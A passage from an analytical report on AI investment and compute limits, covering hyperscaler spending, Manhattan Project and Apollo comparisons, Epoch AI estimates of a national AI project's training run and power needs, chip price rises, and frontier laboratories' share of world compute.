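The two estimates are compatible. A firm that expects a 2.7-fold gain has no reason to invest as if AI were about to do all human work. GATE's planner also counts every benefit to society, while a firm counts only the benefits it can charge for. The difference between $25 trillion and $381 billion reflects both firms' lower expectations of AI and their smaller share of the gains, and neither model can separate these two effects.

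### How investors received the plans

A board that wants to spend more also has to consider its shareholders, who have become less patient. Their reaction to spending plans is hard to judge from share prices, though, because firms announce those plans together with their financial results.

| Date | Firm | News about spending | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Alphabet | Forecast for the year up to $91–93 billion, against analysts' $81 billion | +6.2% after hours |
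| July 2026 | Alphabet | Forecast for the year up to as much as $205 billion, from at most $190 billion | −7% |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | Forecast for the year unchanged, "significantly" more in 2027 | −12.3% |
| October 2026 | Amazon | Well over $220 billion in 2027 | About −7% after hours |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Less than expected in the third quarter | About +4% after hours |
| Autumn 2026 | Nebius | $40–45 billion in 2027, more than its market value | About −11% |

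The 2025 figures come from CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025), the July fall from Mint (2026), and the autumn reactions from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*.

Alphabet's October fall was its worst day on record and wiped out about $496 billion of market value. But International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026) also reports that search advertising slowed and that profit fell far short of expectations, mainly because of a loss on Alphabet's SpaceX shares. Free cash flow was also clearly negative, when analysts had expected it to be close to zero. The July fall is better evidence about spending, because Alphabet had just raised its forecast.

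Investors also fear that firms will fall behind by spending too little, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Before Anthropic's share sale closed, investors had asked for several times as many shares as the company was offering, according to Business Today. Even so, the proposed valuation of $1.4 trillion was below the $2 trillion under discussion earlier in the year.

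So far, falling share prices haven't changed spending plans. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts to think of the spending as "a long-range planning process" (TechCentral.ie, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*, 2026). But a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Selling new shares worth 5% of Alphabet would have raised about $205 billion before the October fall, compared with $180 billion after it.

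Analysts have repeatedly underestimated how much these firms would spend. In August 2026 Mint published a Barron's analysis of more than a decade of capex forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Over the past decade analysts had raised their estimates by an average of 33%. They had already raised their estimates for the 2027 financial year by 183%, the largest revision in at least ten years for all five firms. The estimate for Alphabet rose by 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion, while Microsoft's rose by 78%. Goldman Sachs thought the new figures were still probably too low.

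These are changes in forecasts, and nobody will know the actual errors for 2027 until the year is over. But analysts in the mid-2020s consistently expected executives to stop spending much sooner than they have. Jones made the opposite error in 2020, when he expected executives to spend much sooner than they did.

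## What a government project could spend

A government can tax, borrow and order suppliers to serve it first, and it does not have to win over shareholders. Most estimates of what the United States could spend on AI start from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, or from the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. These are the best-known cases in which the US government chose a single technical goal and funded it quickly. Carey, Branwen and Jones all used one or both.

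The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* explains why the money came so readily. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each responded to a threat, had one clear goal, and produced something for the government's own use. The bomb cost $2.2 billion, fifteen times the first estimate of about $148 million. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the project. Congress funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. Energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private customers would buy. Its funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak for each of the other two.

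AI looks more like energy research in this respect, because private firms develop it and sell it to private customers. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI and the bomb polar opposites because the government started the bomb project and ran all of it. The United States paid the historical sums for a weapon and for a race with a rival state, and it may not pay as much for something that companies already finance.

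### Three ways to convert the cost

The size of a past government project can be measured by its total cost in today's money, its share of GDP in its most expensive year, or that share applied to today's GDP. The last row of the table uses a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, the figure behind Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
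| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same share of today's GDP, per year | $122 billion | $122 billion |

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the total cost in today's money at about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250 billion to $300 billion for Apollo. These totals are 1.6 times and about three times the 2008 figures, so general inflation can't explain both increases. The Apollo figure probably uses a different price index or includes related space programmes.

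Share of GDP is a better guide than inflation-adjusted cost to what a state could spend, because it measures how much of the economy the state was willing to redirect. It also gives much larger sums. Spending the Manhattan Project's peak annual share of GDP for one year would now cost more than three times the whole project's inflation-adjusted cost.

Epoch AI uses 0.8% of GDP for Apollo, or $244 billion a year at today's GDP, but that share is meant to cover all of NASA. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, NASA's whole budget was 0.6%, and NASA would have needed about $6 billion to reach 0.8%. Carey's figure for NASA was even lower, at 0.5%.

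Jones's figure of a trillion dollars for Apollo is ten times the program's total cost in 2008 dollars, mainly because he converted the cost as a share of GDP. The same 1966 figures imply a GDP of about $750 billion, so Apollo's total cost was about 2.6% of one year's output. The same share of US GDP in 2020 was about $540 billion, roughly half of Jones's figure.

### From dollars to a training run

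In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) worked out how large a training run such budgets could buy. They imagined the US government starting a project that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo program's at their peaks. They assumed political support and examined the physical limits.

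Their first calculation assumes $244 billion a year for three years, followed by a training run of 100 days:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times \$244\text{bn} \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for things other than hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing speed as the year before. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach 40% of their peak speed. The final factor of 2 reflects the assumption that the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the chips' peak speed.

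The second calculation adds up the chips that American firms would own anyway, instead of using historical budgets. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware then in the country at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's sales and four years of depreciation. Extending the trend in those sales added about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 this would come to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they said could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. On the first calculation's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, those chips would perform only 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65% utilisation.

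Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 400 times that of Grok 4, which came out a week after they published. They thought the project would put AI about two years ahead of schedule. They started from Grok 3, from February 2025, and the project's run would be 500 times larger. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size in the summer of 2029, and if it grows fivefold, around the end of 2028. At those rates, the project would gain between one year and a little over a year and a half.

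The first calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions, and most of the plausible changes lower the result.

| Change to the first calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Prices 30% higher because of the extra demand | 9.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Only chips bought between July 2025 and mid-September 2027 | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Utilisation of 25% | 7.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.4% of GDP, as for Apollo alone | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
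| 16-bit numbers | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| All of these together | 9 × 10²⁷ |

The table includes a row about dates because three years of purchases starting in July 2025 would last until mid-2028, but a 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to start in September 2027. The combined case is probably too pessimistic, since chips usually get closer to their peak speed with 16-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Even in that case, the run would be almost 20 times the size of Grok 4's.

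Berg and Ho were not predicting that the project would happen, and they gave several caveats. A government might start such a project only because of a war, perhaps over Taiwan, and Nvidia might then be unable to deliver the chips. Large purchases would push up prices. Trial runs would also take time, which Berg and Ho suspected was partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

### How much power it would need

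Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average consumption. This looks low, because OpenAI had about 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million would need about 30 GW.

The power estimate starts from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 27 million chips would draw 34 GW, or 38 GW with a tenth added for cooling and other losses. Multiplying by the utilisation of 0.4 gives 15 GW. The estimate also assumes that chips do 40% more computation per watt each year. Most of the 27 million would be newer than the H100, so this roughly halves the total.

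The gap between 30 GW and 7.4 GW is a factor of about four. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.5, and more efficient chips account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

Recent data support the assumption about efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Capacity therefore grows about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computation per watt rises by 43%. At 40% a year, efficiency would reach 1.6 times that of OpenAI's 2025 fleet in about 17 months, and the project would have two years.

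The utilisation factor is much harder to defend. A chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed uses more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also draws power while it moves data or waits for other chips. The electricity supply also has to cover the highest draw, which matters especially in a single training run, where the chips work in step. Without this factor the estimate is 18.5 GW, though the true requirement may be a little lower if the chips never all reach their maximum draw at once.

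Needing 18.5 GW rather than 7.4 GW changes the conclusion that electricity would be easy to find. Berg and Ho pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that power companies planned to install in 2027, which is enough for 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also considered expanding sites already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking electricity from nearby plants. By their figures, supplying 7.4 GW would take a few per cent of each state's generating capacity, while supplying 18.5 GW would take about 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's.

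Power would still take up a small share of the budget. Berg and Ho priced gas generation for 7.4 GW at about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, or 8% of a year's budget at the higher of their two rates. Time is the bigger problem, because power plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. The project could spread its run over several sites, each with its own supply. Berg and Ho analysed a single site as the worst case.

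### Private firms already spend as much

By early 2026, companies were investing in AI at about the rate Berg and Ho had imagined for a national project. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that spending on data centres, computing hardware and networking equipment for AI was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter, or about $244 billion at an annual rate. She put spending on all computing infrastructure at about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of about 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI now puts the total at 1.4%, so AI's share may be closer to 0.7% of GDP.

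The national accounts do not list AI spending separately. Epoch AI therefore extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributes any spending above it to AI, though some of that excess may be ordinary business computing. It then adds official figures for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment.

Other estimates are much higher. Roeloffs (2026) reports in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* that the research firm TS Lombard expects AI and data-centre investment to reach about 2% of GDP in 2026. The firm attributes more than 80% of an $800 billion worldwide total, or at least $640 billion, to the United States. Its estimate is higher partly because spending has risen quickly since the first quarter, and it may also count more kinds of infrastructure. The four hyperscalers' planned capex would be 2.4% of American GDP, but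 they spend some of it abroad. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that capex figures include spending unrelated to AI and leave out data centres that firms lease. They also find that imported equipment offsets much of the investment's effect on GDP growth. This does not affect a comparison of budgets, because firms have to pay for the equipment wherever it comes from.

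On any of these estimates, private investment in AI is now a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project or Apollo was. Individual firms have caught up too. In 2020, 0.4% of GDP was about $84 billion, four times the capex of Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Today it is $122 billion, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend more than that in 2026.

A year of Manhattan-scale funding would therefore pay for the hardware of 6 to 12 training runs the size of 2026's largest, which is not enough for a dramatically larger model. Alphabet's capital expenditure for the year would pay for more such runs, although a government could put its whole budget into one project.

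### What a state could still add

A government could mainly change how the existing chips are divided up. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, even without new power plants, and would advance AI by about a year. Rival firms could pool their compute only by agreement, and would probably need an exemption from competition law.

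A government could also decide how the pooled chips are used. It could free chips for 100 days by suspending service to customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but it would have to compensate the firms and explain the suspension to their users. It would gain less from suspending research, because a run that large needs more experiments than usual.

The second advantage is that the federal government can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. It used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power to claim scarce materials. In a shortage, a government with priority can get chips at close to the contract price instead of outbidding other buyers, and the buyers behind it in the queue bear the loss. But priority does not increase the supply of chips in the short run,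 and American law has only indirect force over the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips.

The same power could speed up electricity connections and construction permits, but data centres face local resistance. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centres were on local ballots in November 2026, and that voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A government that took a tenth of a state's generating capacity for one training run would make the problem of electricity bills much worse.

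Finally, a state could spend far more than it did on either historical project. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project at 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which implies that the federal government's wartime spending was about 40% of GDP. Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model caps spending at 1% of GDP, now about $305 billion, but a country that thought its survival depended on AI might spend 5%, or $1.5 trillion a year.

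At that level, the first calculation above gives 7.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about six times the published result. At fivefold growth a year, the trend would take about 14 months to produce an increase of that size. The calculation also assumes that the chips exist, but an order 50% larger than the world's current AI capex would mostly raise prices until chipmakers built new factories. Very large public budgets would therefore matter most if they came early enough to pay for factories and power plants as well as chips.

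### What governments have proposed

The closest thing to an official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to Berg and Ho, its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In the following months, the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI with the Manhattan Project.

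That department's programme is much smaller and has a different purpose. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal funding. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. Officials compare the mission's urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, but $5 billion is 4% of what the US would spend in one year at the Manhattan Project's share of today's GDP.

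AI developers have promised the mission $2.4 billion worth of compute, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). If used for training, that would be enough for at least one run the size of this year's largest. Berg and Ho imagined the government funding the firms' work, but here the firms are supplying compute to a government project.

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as partial public ownership, which the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also supports. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes one version, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic would stay out. Donated shares would entitle the public to some of the profits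 but would not give OpenAI more money for training. The government would add to the spending overhang only if it paid for new shares.

Since the summer, the debate in Washington has been more about safety than funding. In September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as part of Trump's preference for "self-policing". In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, with the stated aim of keeping the United States in the lead. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify what the group would do.

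Competition with China remains the most likely reason for a larger public role. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that the United States has no competitive alternative to China's cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The report also finds that state policy and capital support China's open-weight strategy. But public money can't quickly make up for a lack of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

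Shortly before the November elections, House Democrats drafted a resolution under which Congress would refuse to use public money to rescue insolvent AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. Such a resolution could affect spending even if no company ever needs rescuing, because lenders accept more risk when they expect a rescue.

The Democrats won both chambers in those elections. Landes reports that two bills already in committee, one by Sanders in the Senate and one by Greg Casar in the House, would stop developers from training models with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Even GPT-4 used about twice the proposed limit, and Grok 4 used 50 times the limit.

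## How much computing power the money could buy

Unless Congress sets such a limit, the size of the largest training runs will depend on how many chips developers can get for their money. An informal guess puts the largest run of 2026 at 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run 100 times larger would take 10²⁹ FLOP. To finish it in 100 days at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 29 million H100-equivalents with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. The run would cost $100 billion to $220 billion at today's rental prices, but a developer with that much money would still have to take most of the chips from other users or wait for factories to make them.

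### Prices rise before output does

Jones raised this problem in 2020, estimating that GPT-3 had needed about 500 V100s for a year, worth $5 million, or 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A run 100 times larger would then take a whole quarter's sales, and several firms attempting one at the same time could exhaust the supply. Nvidia's accounts show data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter to April 2020, so the true share was nearer 0.4%. But Jones also allowed a full year for the run. Finishing the larger run in 33 days, a typical length for large models, would have required about 550,000 chips worth $5.5 billion, more than a year of Nvidia's data-centre sales at that quarter's rate.

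Until factories make more chips, a new buyer can only outbid existing users. Suppose the world's chips can supply *S* chip-hours during the run, everyone else spends a fixed sum *E* on them, and the new buyer has a budget *B*. If the price adjusts until buyers take every chip-hour, the new buyer gets

$$\text{compute} = S \times \frac{B}{B + E}$$

At $2 an hour, 100 days on 16 million H100-equivalents are worth about $77 billion. A buyer with $1 billion gets 1.3% of the chip-hours, and one with $100 billion gets 57%. A hundred times the money buys only 44 times the compute because the price more than doubles. In practice the buyer would probably get less, because long contracts tie up many of the chips and users who earn a lot from their chips would spend more to keep them.

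Prices rose sharply in 2026 without any order on that scale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected H100 prices to fall as newer chips arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its price index, but it also arranges rentals and sells market data, so it has a commercial interest in the market. Other sources report increases too. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, reports that the hourly price of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. The investor site Kavout reports that Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price by a further 17% in October.

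A memory shortage made things worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return. For a while, higher prices therefore reduced the supply of chips for rent. Memory makers can shift production from phones and laptops to AI, but they have already done much of this. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

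CoreWeave has also raised its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. A developer that needs chips for 100 days would have to pay for three years, 11 times as long, so it would need to find other work for them or sublet them.

Chip production does respond to demand, but slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more. The bottlenecks have mostly been high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips) and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, projected that these two steps would allow AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

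### What became of Jones's other limits

Jones also worried that the scaling law might fail. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, less than three times the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. To use compute efficiently, they put most of any increase into larger models, so the training data grew only with about the quarter power of compute. Beyond the breaking point, the law would predict a lower loss than any model could reach with so little data. They warned that this point might be ten times higher or lower.

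Training took about 240,000 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-4 and about 5.8 million for Grok 4, and both models were far better than GPT-3. Developers got past the predicted breakdown by changing how they scaled up models. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, which Epoch AI uses in its study, parameters and training data increase in equal proportion.

This made training data a more serious constraint than Jones expected. He thought a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens, and pointed out that the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. At the Chinchilla proportion of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 32 trillion tokens. There has been enough text so far. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about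 500 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Training once on all 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 160 times the compute used for Grok 4.

Jones was least sure about the limit set by networking. Faster chips have since removed much of the difficulty, because fewer have to be connected. He had in mind 500,000 V100s, enough for 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. At the speed he assumed, they could do 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about the same as the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. With the V100's tensor cores included, they would match about 57,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 at 100,000 in September 2024.

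Much larger runs may still hit this limit. As a developer spreads a run over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more time waiting. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) finds that these delays limit scaling beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The limit might rise if developers can process much more data between updates to the model.

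Finally, Jones estimated the cost of running the finished model. GPT-3 could produce 500 pages for a dollar, and a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which he still considered cheap. But with parameters and training data in the Chinchilla proportion, a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have only 9 times its parameters, so a page would cost about 2 cents even on 2020 hardware.

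Recent prices are in the same range. SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens in early 2026, or about a third of a cent for a page of 700 tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or about 4 cents a page. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

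Running costs matter now because models are used so much. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is based on rough proxies such as Google's token counts, which don't show how large the models were. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* has since reported that capacity for agents, which work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, serving customers will compete with training for the same chips.

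### Four limits to 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four resources would allow, without considering whether anyone would pay for it.

| Resource | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
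| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits a run because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. The estimate for data has the widest range because nobody knows how much images and video would help a language model. That range leaves out synthetic data, which is generated by models, and by the study's rough estimate, using it would double the compute needed for training.

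Epoch AI considered all four limits together and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1-405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

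The study assumed that the best-supplied laboratory would put about 26% of the world's stock of chips into a single run, with a range of 16% to 40%. That is generous, because OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the operating stock at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for research, or 5% to 7.5% of the world's stock. A laboratory could suspend other work during an important run, but it would have to suspend a great deal to reach 26%. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

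Later estimates of the power needed are similar or higher. In April 2025, Epoch AI extended the trend in the largest AI supercomputers. On that trend, the largest in June 2030 would need 2 million chips of that year's type, $200 billion and 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money but would find it much harder to get the power. In a later white paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated that the largest individual runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The upper part of that range exceeds the 2024 study's estimate of what a single site could supply, so developers would have to spread runs that large over several sites.

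The supply of chips has grown faster than the study expected. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. The industry had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total sales will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026 and 137 million by the end of 2027.

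But if a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, as it has historically, customers would have to spend 1.9 times as much each year to buy 2.5 times as much computing power. Yearly investment would then rise from roughly $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $3.5 trillion in 2028.

### Who uses the chips that already exist

A laboratory can also grow by taking over chips from other users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far this could go by comparing the compute of five developers with the world total. It warned that the estimates were more tentative than its usual data work. They cover the chips each developer used at the end of 2025, including rented ones, measured by peak speed.

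| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its own figure of 1.9 GW of data-centre power | Up to 30% too high if the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo putting its power at 1.4 GW, and the size of one Amazon campus | The memo is a rival's estimate |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | The known size of its two Memphis data centres | Its use of smaller sites |
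| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business | The cloud half includes Google's own Gemini models for business customers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 | Meta has since moved towards frontier AI and begun renting chips |

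For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted power into computing capacity by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible hourly prices and got a similar answer. The evidence for Anthropic conflicts, since the memo implies it had about 70% of OpenAI's power, but its cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's use of many Amazon chips, which are cheaper but less energy-efficient, could help explain the gap. Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year.

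The world total is also uncertain, because chips take time to install after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it is six months, only 12 million were. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of 16 million and 14% of 12 million, which explains the published range of 10% to 15%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as 5 percentage points. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI assumed that their frontier laboratories used half of it, or roughly 15%. Together the five developers had between 35% and 50%, and Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. That conclusion depends a good deal on the assumption about Google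 and Meta. If their laboratories used two thirds of the companies' chips, the five developers could have had as much as 57%.

The remaining chips already run recommender systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and AI for biology and robotics. To use these chips, the leading laboratories have to pay enough to displace the current users, many of whom have long contracts.

### When the headroom runs out

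OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example of how quickly they could take over the rest. Suppose their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world's triples. Their compute then grows a third faster than the total, and after *t* years their share is

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

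The share doubles to 40% in about 2.5 years and reaches 80% in a little under five years. The room to grow would run out sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same time.

The result depends heavily on both growth rates. World compute may already be growing more slowly than in the example, since the sales trend implies growth of about 2.6-fold in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but prices are rising too, so it is hard to say how much capacity this spending buys.

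| Growth of the two laboratories | Growth of the world total | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× a year | 2.6× a year | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3.4× a year | 2.6× a year | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |

The last row uses a growth rate close to the one implied by OpenAI's plans. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power grows 2.5-fold a year and its computing capacity grows about 3.4-fold.

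Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. If investment in 2027 is around $1 trillion, Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It therefore expects that within a few years frontier laboratories will grow more slowly, dominate the industry, or both. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

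Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Chips remain useful for years, so even constant spending adds to the stock of computing power. If yearly spending stayed at the level needed for 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and chips improved by 30% a year, the world total would still grow 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029. Laboratories could also keep training new models with the compute they had.

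### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

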